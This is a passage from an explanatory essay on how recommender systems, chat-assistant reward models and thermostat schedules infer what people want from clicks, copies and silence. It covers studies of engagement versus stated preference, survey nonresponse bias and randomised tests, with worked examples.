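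The method often helped in Chen and colleagues' tests. It raised a standard measure of ranking quality for a model called LightGCN from 0.249 with random negatives to 0.304 on a set of film ratings. The score for an older and simpler model stayed at 0.238. Better guesses about exposure may not explain all of LightGCN's gain. Its score also rose, to 0.279, with negatives chosen because the model scored them highest among the unclicked items, which makes the training pairs harder without regard to exposure. The tests used ratings of films, shops and products, which don't record what people saw and passed over.

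Other methods rely on the model's own predictions. *Correct and Weight* (2026) reduces the penalty on unclicked items that the model predicts the user may want. *Inverse Learning with Extremely Sparse Feedback for Recommendation* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for full-screen video feeds, which have no clicks. It counts a long stay as liking and a quick skip as disliking, which leaves many slow skips unclear. It trains the model on each unclear video as both liked and disliked, with more weight on the label to which the model assigns a higher probability. Under its formula, a video with a predicted 80 percent chance of being liked gets 98 percent of its weight as "liked".

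A program that raises a prediction from 80 percent to 98 is using its own guess as evidence. Lin and colleagues therefore check each update against clearly labelled videos they held back, and reverse or discard it if it makes the predictions worse. They report a 9.25 percent improvement over earlier methods in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a disliked one.

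An item can be a better negative example for training without being something the person is known to dislike. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), which proposes another way to find negatives in customer data, warns that its results can reflect what a company showed people in the past and "should not be interpreted as recovering a customer's unobserved dislike".

### Satisfied users who don't copy the answer

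Developers of chat assistants often train a reward model, a program that scores answers as users would, and then train the assistant to get high scores. Ratings for training the reward model are expensive, but logs record many small actions, such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to learn from those actions when a satisfied user may just read the answer and leave.

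They divide cases into four groups, according to whether the user is satisfied and whether she is in a situation where she would copy an answer she liked. Only satisfied users in such a situation copy anything. When a user doesn't copy, the formula for unclicked items applies again, with w as the chance that she is satisfied and s as the chance that a satisfied user copies. Suppose 70 percent of users are satisfied. If 80 percent of satisfied users copy answers to factual questions, the chance that someone who didn't copy is satisfied falls to 32 percent. If only 5 percent of satisfied users copy anything from a casual conversation, that chance is 69 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from the missing copy.

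The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate satisfaction and another to estimate the chance of copying. It uses both to work out how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each group, retrains the networks with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. The table compares it with a model that treats every uncopied answer as bad. The scores are R², the share of the variation in people's real ratings that the reward model explains.

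| Dataset | Uncopied means bad | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.787 |

The advantage was greatest when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10 percent of them acted and about 0.10 when 90 percent did. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train assistants. On HarmBench, a safety test, one assistant scored 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.838 when trained with the simpler model.

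These gains come from copying that the researchers simulated using datasets of rated answers, assuming, as the method does, that people copy only answers they are satisfied with. Real users may copy a wrong answer to complain about it, or copy faulty code before finding out that it fails. The safety result needs particular caution because the simulated copying was based on harmfulness ratings, and someone who asks for dangerous instructions might copy exactly the answers that raters marked as worst.

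The copy rate also gives only the product of two chances, the chance that an answer satisfies a user and the chance that a satisfied user copies it. If 8 percent of users copy an answer, it may have satisfied 80 percent of all users, a tenth of whom copied it, or 10 percent, four fifths of whom copied it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the four groups are right, but copy data alone can't confirm that they are right. A developer could check the estimates by asking some of the users who didn't copy whether the answer satisfied them.

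### What the corrected rates leave out

When the propensities are right, these corrections estimate what people would click if they saw it, which may differ from what they value. People regret some clicks and benefit from many items they never click.

Suppose A, the item with the corrected rate of 10 percent, is a headline that gives the result of a match, and B is a headline that withholds it. Of the 800 people who examined A, 720 didn't click. If half of those 720 only wanted the result, A satisfied 440 of the 800, or 55 percent, including the 80 who clicked. B satisfied at most the 20 percent who clicked. The correction for position was accurate, but it moved the ranker towards the headline that satisfied a smaller share of its readers.

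## Checking whether engagement matches what people value

Researchers have studied how closely engagement matches what people value, some by building models of users and others by asking people about the posts in their feeds.

### Two selves in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach.

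Their model of a feed splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and after each item it carries on automatically with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Only when the impulsive self has no urge to continue can the reflective self decide whether to leave. The reflective self gets a value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, then,

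items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the terms with p cover the later items, which take up its time without bringing it any value.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
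|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that raised p from 0 to 0.8 would see sessions grow by 80 percent while the user lost 80 percent of the benefit. If it instead kept p at 0 and found content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 8/9, sessions would also last nine items, but the net value would be 9. The platform can't tell from session length alone which change it made. The bottom of the table also shows that a very heavy user might suddenly delete an account, because use keeps rising until the reflective self expects a loss from every visit.

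Use and value can rise together for a while if the more tempting items are also more valuable, so moreish content isn't always bad for people. Use can also mislead without any temptation. For example, someone may sit through a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably high in both value and moreishness.

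In the model, a person's real preferences are those of their reflective self. This assumption is open to the objection that Infante and colleagues raised against imagining a rational agent inside each person. Someone may enjoy an aimless hour of videos and disown it afterwards only because scrolling has a bad reputation. The algebra also can't show how often people's use of a real platform differs from what they value.

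### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people value on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and, for each one, described the author's emotions and their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

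The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also favoured partisan tweets and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and people felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets it selected (0.17). It did make readers slightly happier as well as angrier (0.12).

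An advantage of 0.06 is very small. If answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement timeline would score higher than a random recent one about 52 percent of the time. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with the latest tweets first. So the ranking increased use, but users rated its tweets barely higher than the latest ones, and it chose political tweets that they wanted less.

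Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Its drawback was that hostility fell almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, they greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more of their own side.

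The simulation drew from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked, so it may understate what a platform could do with all its tweets. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. People who say they don't want angry political tweets may also be describing what they wish they preferred.

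### Feeds built from what people say they want

In experiments published in 2026, people asked for something different from what engagement ranking gives them, but how much they benefited from getting it varied between experiments.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts into the feed they wanted. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, on a score that gives most weight to the top of each list. The top of the engagement feed also did worse on trustworthiness. Unlike the simulated Twitter timeline, the participants' feeds kept a similar amount of material from across the political divide. However, the participants only arranged a feed once for researchers, which is easier than reading it every day.

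In a longer study by Barua and colleagues, 15 people used a browser extension for YouTube Shorts during ten days of ordinary browsing. The extension lets people describe what they want to see more of or avoid. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates watching and liking on the user's behalf to change what YouTube's ranker recommends. One group received small prompts while they browsed and had their feeds adjusted automatically. The other group had to update their preferences and start each adjustment themselves. Videos that people wanted made up 49.3 percent of the prompted group's feeds and 58.7 percent of their watch time, compared with 20.3 and 21.0 percent for the other group. People watched what they had asked for when the feed supplied it, so their earlier viewing can't have been a full record of their tastes.

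Asking people what they want may not improve their feed if the way they have to answer is poor. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that 48 percent of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, while 29 percent preferred the baseline. When participants filled in a structured set-up by hand, 33 percent preferred the resulting feed and 28 percent the baseline, a difference that chance could easily explain.

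Sometimes engagement and stated interest rise together. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys in which viewers rated how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Only 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb had identified as true interests actually were. The company trained a model on the ratings and gave a modest boost to videos that the model predicted people would rate highly. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

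This is good evidence that a ranker can improve on both measures when it starts from poor guesses about what interests people, but weaker evidence that the two measures generally agree. Meta used much the same survey question to train the model and to judge it, and a company has less reason to launch, or write about, a change that pleased people but led them to use the product less.

Rankers that serve some other purpose can make the experience worse. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives aimed mainly to reduce hostility between parties, and none ranked posts by what each user asked for. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one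 by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But an index of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the versions that added news or inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these versions may have displaced posts that people valued.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. All these effects are small, but anyone judging the new rankers by time spent would have approved them on X and rejected them on the other two sites. The survey showed a slight loss overall.

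### Whether staying is a judgement

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that using the app is voluntary. People may watch one more video on impulse, but coming back every day for years looks like a decision, and people who got nothing from a feed would presumably leave.

The two-selves model partly supports this reply. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so someone who keeps visiting must expect at least to break even. But in the example, the user who watches ten items a session also keeps visiting, and gains nothing. As long as people forecast well, continued use rules out a net loss, but it doesn't show that they gain much. The reflective self also has to be the one opening the app. If someone opens it out of habit whenever they're in a queue, continued use no longer rules out a net loss. Kleinberg and colleagues don't model habit, and they note that models of addiction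 also let past use change how people feel with and without the product. A person might then keep using a feed because stopping has become unpleasant.

Studying people who leave a feed is a more direct test, because they should miss it if it was worth a lot to them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022) that induced people to stop using social media. Those who stopped didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This counts against the view that heavy use reflects a large benefit. But people may also value things besides happiness, such as hearing from relatives or knowing the news, and an average can hide people who lost something important.

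In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active X users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one also increased use of X compared with staying (by 0.14 standard deviations on an index of engagement), with no significant change in wellbeing. At the start, 76 percent of all participants were on the algorithmic feed, but because it was X's default, this is weak evidence that they had judged it better.

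Some evidence suggests that engagement can match what people value. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports from its interviews that some people turned off personalised recommendations and later turned them back on, because the feed without them was much less relevant and engaging. These people had at least tried both feeds before choosing.

If returning is more deliberate than scrolling, a ranker might do better by predicting who will come back. *Retentive Relevance* tests a survey question about whether people intend to return. The answers predicted next-day use better than engagement signals or other survey questions did, and a ranker that used them improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day trial. But two weeks may be too short to see heavy users quit, and even an accurate forecast of who will return can't distinguish people who value the feed from those who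 return out of habit.

### What it takes to steer a ranker

A dissatisfied user who doesn't want to leave could try to train the feed by ignoring what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when this is worth the effort. In this version of the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. The ranker uses her decisions to infer what kind of user she is, and recommends whatever it predicts will hold her longest.

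One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, and that the ranker plays the singer by default because most other listeners like it. If she accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses the first song, she gets nothing for it, and in the simplest case 10 for every song afterwards. After five songs, both choices have given her 40. Refusing pays only if she looks further ahead than that:

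horizon > b / (b − a) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

Here b is the value of what she prefers and a is the value of what tempts her. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the threshold would be 20. The threshold is therefore highest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she wants. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts everything, so her record looks like a satisfied fan's.

The threshold applies when listeners with other tastes mostly determine what the ranker predicts. If enough people share her taste and act on it, the ranker may play calm music without her sacrificing anything.

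A button that takes a little effort to press can lower the threshold, because it lets her object without giving up every tempting song. With the button it becomes

horizon > (b − (a × s − c)) / (b − a)

where c is the cost of pressing it and s is the time a calm song holds her as a share of the time the singer does. If s is one half and c is 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the ranker knows how each kind of user behaves. Someone who doesn't know whether the button works has less reason to press it.

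Other people's clicks affect a feed too, and some users try to use this. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to change what others saw. The paper also models a ranker that learns too little about a minority with unusual tastes and so recommends popular items to them. A group from the majority can correct this by engaging with a niche item more than they care to. They have to do this enough for the ranker to learn the minority's tastes, but not so much that it mistakes them for members of the minority.

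Fedorova and colleagues then trained a book recommender on Goodreads data, altered as if 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books had added niche ones to their shelves. Recommendations for niche readers improved, with little loss of overall accuracy. In the theoretical model, such campaigns can even benefit a platform that wants engagement, although participants mean them as a protest. A designer who treats every click as a sign of the clicker's own taste would misread these users, and YouTube's ranker would likewise draw the wrong inference from the viewing that Barua and colleagues' extension simulated.

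### Controls that few people use

Most platforms have buttons for objecting. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a survey in which about 56 percent of respondents knew that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of those asked whether they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, about 83 percent said they had.

Platforms report much lower figures. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), on most platforms at most a few percent of users actively use ranking controls other than following accounts. Both sets of figures can be right, since many people may have used a control once without making a habit of it. The low figure matters more for a ranker because it means nearly all users send no objection in a typical period, whatever they think of their feeds.

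People may stop pressing "Not interested" because they see little result. Some interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* found that platforms didn't respond to it effectively or immediately. Barua and colleagues add that a user with a general preference, such as fewer gaming videos, has to reject videos one at a time and guess whether the ranker has inferred the general preference.

Better controls alone don't solve this. In Barua and colleagues' study, people who received no prompts refined their preferences an average of 0.14 times each, or about once in the whole group, while those who received prompts averaged 11.5 times each. The unprompted group wasn't happier with its feeds, which contained far fewer of the videos its members wanted. They were also more likely to forget that the extension existed or lose track of what they had asked for.

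In *PILOT* (2025), ten people tried three sets of feed controls. With the fullest set, nine used the buttons on individual posts, but only four wrote a request in their own words, because the other controls already gave people what they wanted. When someone doesn't use a control, it can therefore also mean that they don't need it. One participant wanted about 10 percent of the feed to ignore their instructions so that it could still surprise them. A ranker that followed every stated preference exactly would have disappointed that person.

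### When the ranker changes the preference

A feed also influences what people come to like, whereas the comparison so far has treated their preferences as something a ranker either matches or misses. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, and became more likely to follow conservative activists (0.18). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on either.

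A recommendation can lead someone to follow an account, which looks like a deliberate choice and still affects what they see after they turn the algorithm off. At the end of the trial, the researchers checked what people would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who hadn't.

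The contrast between switching on and switching off could also arise because people who had already chosen the chronological feed differed from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect of switching on is more certain because the researchers compared randomly assigned groups that had started on the same feed.

A ranker can change what its users want, which makes later agreement between the ranker and its users hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users want posts from political activists, and a ranker shows those posts to everyone. A year later, 200 more users have come to want them. A survey now finds that the posts suit 500 users, so the ranker's success rate has risen from 30 to 50 percent, although it has learned nothing about its users. If it had shown everyone gardening posts instead, a survey might have found a similar improvement. In either case, users'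 clicks, follows and sincere survey answers would support the ranker's choice.

The same process affects the comparison in Milli and colleagues' audit. They used the latest tweets from followed accounts as a baseline for what people had chosen for themselves, but they acknowledge that Twitter's ranking had helped determine whom people followed. So the audit may understate how far the ranking moved people's timelines from what they would have chosen without it.

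A preference that a feed helped to create can still be genuine and harmless. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation may always be grateful for it. But her enjoyment doesn't show that the ranker detected an existing taste for jazz, or that she wouldn't have found it otherwise. To establish either, the platform would need to know what she wanted before the recommendations began, or how the tastes of similar people developed without them.

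## Testing the inference with surveys and randomised changes

A designer can check an inference from silence by asking some of the silent people what they think, or by changing what the system does for a random group and watching how that group reacts. Both need little data compared with what the log already holds, because a few hundred people chosen at random can represent a million.

### Asking a random sample

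Suppose a thermostat company assumes that 95 percent of its silent users are content with its latest schedule change. It could test this as follows:

1. List everyone who didn't react to the change.
2. Choose people from the list at random, regardless of how content the system thinks they are.
3. Send each of them one short question the same evening, such as "Would you rather have had the old temperature tonight?"
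4. Compare the answers with what the system inferred.

People forget how a room felt, which is also why Pathak and colleagues surveyed households so soon after thermostat changes.

Say 400 people answer, and 328 of them (82 percent) are content. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) = 0.038, or about 4 percentage points

If the 400 are typical, the true share is probably between 78 and 86 percent. The company assumed that 50,000 of a million silent users were discontented, but the survey suggests about 180,000.

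Careless answers could explain part of the gap. But if 95 percent were really content and careless people were equally likely to pick yes or no, 29 percent of all answers would have to be careless to bring the result down to 82 percent.

The answers can also show whether the system can tell contented people from discontented ones. Suppose it gave half of the respondents a 99 percent chance of being content and the other half a 91 percent chance. If 82 percent of each half are content, its predictions don't help identify who is discontented. If 90 percent of the first half and 74 percent of the second are content, the system is overconfident but has correctly identified which half has more discontented people.

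A survey question has to match the inference it is meant to test. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta, compares three questions about recommended videos: whether people would return for similar posts, whether the video was worth their time, and whether it matched their interests. Answers to the first question correlated at 0.63 with answers to the second and 0.58 with answers to the third, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. Likewise, someone who didn't mind a cooler room tonight may not want one every night.

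### The people who don't answer

The margin of 4 points allows only for chance in who ended up among the 400. Suppose the company asked 2,000 people and 1,600 didn't answer. The share of the 2,000 who are content could be anywhere from 16 percent (328 people), if all 1,600 are discontented, to 96 percent (1,928 people), if all 1,600 are content. Without knowing anything about the 1,600, the company can't rule out its original figure of 95 percent, although that would require 98 percent of them to be content.

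Surveying more people, even 20,000, at the same response rate would leave the range as wide as before, because the gap between the two extremes always equals the share of people who don't answer.

The company would learn more by pursuing 200 of the 1,600 people who didn't answer than by sending 18,000 extra emails. Suppose it picks the 200 at random and tries harder to reach them, with phone calls and a second message. Of these, 160 answer, and 120 are content. All or none of the other 40 could be content, so the share for the 200 is between 60 and 80 percent. Applying those figures to all 1,600 and adding the original 328 gives a range of 64 to 80 percent. Sampling error adds about 5 points at each end, but the company can now reject the figure of 95 percent.

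Large platforms rarely phone users, so they model who responds to surveys. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied a large recommender whose users answered about 2 percent of satisfaction surveys. Response rates rose with satisfaction, so the raw answers overstated how satisfied users were. The researchers trained a neural network to predict both satisfaction and the chance of answering, and weighted each answer by 1 divided by that chance, as ranking systems do with clicks.

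In the thermostat example, suppose half of the 2,000 people use the company's app often and half rarely do.

| | Frequent app users | Rare app users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 300 | 100 |
| Content | 270 (90%) | 58 (58%) |
| Weight of each answer | 3.3 | 10 |

The unweighted result is 82 percent because frequent users gave three quarters of the answers. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the estimate to 74 percent.

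The correction assumes that within each group, people who answer are like people who don't. If discontented people who rarely use the app are also less likely to answer, 74 percent is still too high, and the answers alone can't reveal this. The published tests have the same gap. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested a response model at TikTok on the quarter of users it rated least likely to answer. In this group, the satisfaction model's chance of correctly picking out a disliked video from a pair rose from 71 to 86 percent. But the test included only reluctant users who had answered, and people who never answer may be different.

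In a live test, Christakopoulou and colleagues found that weighting reduced unsatisfying recommendations the most among people with the lowest response rates, and slightly increased them among people with the highest. We would expect this pattern if the unweighted model had favoured people who fill in surveys over those who don't.

Payment can bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a news recommender whose team surveys "passive" readers to learn how satisfied they are, and is investigating whether it needs incentives to get more of them to answer. Offering the payment at random also gives a clue about the people who still don't answer. Suppose 20 percent answer without payment and 82 percent of them are content, while 40 percent answer for $2 and 76 percent of them are content. Then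 70 percent of the people brought in by the payment must be content, since (0.40 × 76 − 0.20 × 82) / 0.20 = 70. The 60 percent who still don't answer may well be even less content. This calculation fails if the money changes what people say, for example by attracting people who click anything to get paid.

Response bias can also distort a comparison between two versions of a system, because a new version may change who answers the survey. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) addresses this problem. Suppose 80 percent of users are satisfied with both versions. With the old version, every user has a 10 percent chance of answering, so the survey gives the right figure. The new version makes dissatisfied users close the app sooner, which halves their chance of answering. Out of 1,000 users, 80 satisfied and 10 dissatisfied users now answer, so satisfaction appears to have risen to 89 percent.

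### Training a ranker on rare answers

Several platforms use survey answers both to rank items and to audit the ranking. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model then predicts the rating each viewer would give. YouTube compares the predictions with survey answers kept out of the training data, but this tests the model only on people who answer surveys. YouTube's public *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the inputs. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest also runs surveys and that most social apps do something similar.

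The predictions are often wrong. When Meta's survey-trained model for Facebook Reels predicted that a video matched someone's interests, it was right 63.2 percent of the time. It identified 66.1 percent of the videos that people said matched their interests, compared with 45.4 percent for the company's earlier rules of thumb.

Behavioural data can also swamp the few survey answers a platform gets, a problem that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has worked on. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire at the bottom of the video that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The questionnaire appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2 percent of them. A million views therefore produce about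 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers, while nearly every view produces a watch time.

Their method, EASQ, gives the answers a separate path through the model:

1. The main part of the ranker learns from behaviour, using pairs of videos in which the user responded better to one than to the other.
2. A second part learns from pairs in which the questionnaire answers favour one video. It uses the main part's description of the user and the video, but its training can't alter that description. It can alter only itself and a small add-on to the ranker.
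3. The main part receives the add-on's output as extra information, and can't alter the add-on.
4. A further training rule, adapted from a method for training language models, pushes the main part to score satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, with the second part as its reference point.

Training minimises

behaviour error + λ₁ × questionnaire error + λ₂ × alignment error

where the last term comes from step 4. Ranking improved as λ₂ increased up to a point and then got worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model neglecting what it had learned from behaviour. Everything happens while the ranker is in use, so new answers can affect it quickly. When the company ranks videos, it uses only the main part's score.

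On past data, EASQ ranked videos about 3 percent better than the strongest earlier method, as judged by questionnaire answers. The researchers then tested it for seven days on 5.1 percent of traffic in two areas of the service.

| Change compared with the existing ranker | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Satisfaction in questionnaires | +0.93% | +0.53% |
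| Dissatisfaction in questionnaires | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

A very small number of survey answers can therefore slightly improve a ranker that already has enormous amounts of behavioural data. Satisfaction and use rose together, as they did at Meta. The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence than the usage figures, because they come from the questionnaire that EASQ was trained on and from the few people who respond to it. The training formula also gives every answer the same weight, so people who rarely answer have little influence.

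The questionnaire also leaves out people who skip a video quickly, so they can't say why they skipped it. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues chose this timing so that people would judge videos they had really watched. The surveys in *Retentive Relevance* appeared at random, including after skipped videos.

To check the questionnaire, Li and colleagues confirmed that people interact more than usual with videos they call satisfying, and less than usual with those they call unsatisfying. This suggests that the answers aren't random, but it can't show which is right when answers and behaviour disagree, which is when a company needs a questionnaire.

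TikTok can use reports and dislikes as a check that doesn't rely on survey answers. Yu and colleagues add their predictions of what users would say in surveys to the scores for likes, shares and follows. After launch, users reported 1.75 percent fewer videos and pressed "dislike" 2.57 percent less often. Few people use those buttons, but they aren't answering a survey when they do, so reports and dislikes are unlikely to share all the same biases as survey answers.

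### Changing something at random

A randomised change can test the inference without asking anyone a question. Suppose the thermostat company lowered the evening setpoint in every home from 21 to 19 °C, and a month later most households haven't touched it. The company picks some of these households at random and resets them to 21. If many of them turn the heating down to 19 again, they had noticed the lower temperature and wanted it, which is much better evidence of approval than leaving the setting alone for a month. If hardly any do, the company has learned that they will tolerate either temperature, but not why.

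Comparing the reactions of households put back to 21 with those of silent households that stay at 19 would be a mistake. The households put back to 21 face a new change, while anyone who strongly disliked 19 has had a month to object and has left the silent group. A fairer test would assign households to groups at random before the change, then move one group to 19 and another to 23, or move one group and leave another alone.

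To find out why people keep whichever setting they have, the company has to vary something besides the setting. It could ask a random group to choose between 19 and 21 with neither selected in advance, and ask them again a few weeks later.

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Households put back to 21 return to 19 | Approval of the new setting |
| Households keep either setting, but make a clear and stable choice when asked | A preference that inertia or inattention had hidden |
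| Households keep either setting, and their choices change from one request to the next | Something close to indifference |
| Households keep either setting and ignore the request | Still unclear, since they may not have seen it |

Small payments can also help identify indifference. Someone who doesn't care should accept 50 cents to have either temperature, while someone who prefers 21 should want more than that to accept 19. But a household that is short of money might take the 50 cents despite preferring 21.

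An experiment on search engines shows how much the conclusion can depend on which of these tests a company runs. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) changed how people came to use Google or its Microsoft rival, Bing. Requiring people to choose a search engine barely increased Bing's share. But when the researchers made Bing the default for Google users, many didn't switch back, much like the passive households in the Sacramento trial. The researchers paid a third group of Google users to try Bing. These users came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep using it.

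Taken alone, the active choice would suggest that nearly everyone who uses Google prefers it, while the default switch would suggest that many are happy with Bing. Allcott and colleagues attribute the second result to inattention, and the paid trial shows that some people had chosen Google without knowing how good Bing was. According to ProMarket's summary of the experiment, Google offers higher quality, but consumers overestimate its advantage. The researchers predict that removing all these obstacles would double Bing's share, but this prediction depends on their model as well as on the experiment.

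Regulators are interested in the same question because they use choice screens, which require people to pick a search engine, to weaken the effect of defaults. Kandula (2026) observes in *Competition by Design* that there is little evidence on whether such measures change markets or benefit consumers. For a thermostat company, the lesson from the search experiment is that a choice between 19 and 21 degrees is better evidence of what people prefer once they have lived with both.

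Holding some users out of a change gives a longer comparison. TikTok also runs reversals, returning some users to an earlier version after launch. In one reversal, Yu and colleagues found that improvements to their survey model had raised long-term retention by 0.01 percent. Only a very large platform could detect an effect that small. If 10 percent of households overrode the old setting, a utility with 500 homes in each group could reliably detect an increase in that share only if it were about 6 percentage points or more.

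A long holdout can also show how people's tastes develop without a feed's recommendations. On a social network the comparison is imperfect, because held-out users still see posts from friends whose tastes the ranker may have changed.

### Whom to ask, and when

Since every question costs some goodwill, a company has to decide where its questions will be most useful. If it judges everyone by the people who speak up, its error is

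share of people who are silent × (satisfaction of the vocal − satisfaction of the silent)

Suppose 40 percent of the households that bought their own thermostat are silent, and vocal households are 5 points less satisfied than silent ones. Judging the whole group by its vocal households would then underestimate satisfaction by 2 points. Suppose also that in rented flats where the landlord installed the thermostat, 90 percent of households are silent, and the few who know how to complain are 30 points more satisfied than the rest because they can get what they want. Judging this group by its vocal households would overestimate satisfaction by 27 points. A small pilot survey of both groups would be enough to show that the rest of the questions should go to the tenants.

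The answer also has to be able to change what the company does. If the company would restore the old schedule when fewer than 80 percent of a group are content, it gains little by surveying a group where earlier surveys put that share between 93 and 97 percent, and more by surveying one where it could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

Serramia and colleagues propose asking individual users about their preferences when confidence in a prediction is low or the matter is sensitive. Confidence would depend on how closely a person resembles others whose preferences are known, and on how many known preferences they share. The system could estimate sensitivity from how often other users forbid the action. It would also repeat its predictions over time, and could ask again when a new prediction disagrees with the old one. They haven't tested this proposal, but the results in *Retentive Relevance*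 give it some support. Survey answers improved predictions of who would return the next day, especially for people with little history on the platform. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for this group and from 0.83 to 0.86 for users overall.

Surveying people only when the system is uncertain never tests the cases where it is confident and wrong. After two years without an override, a thermostat may calculate a 99 percent probability that a tenant is content, when she has never known how to change the temperature. The company should therefore keep part of its survey budget for people chosen at random, and use only their answers to estimate how many silent people are content.

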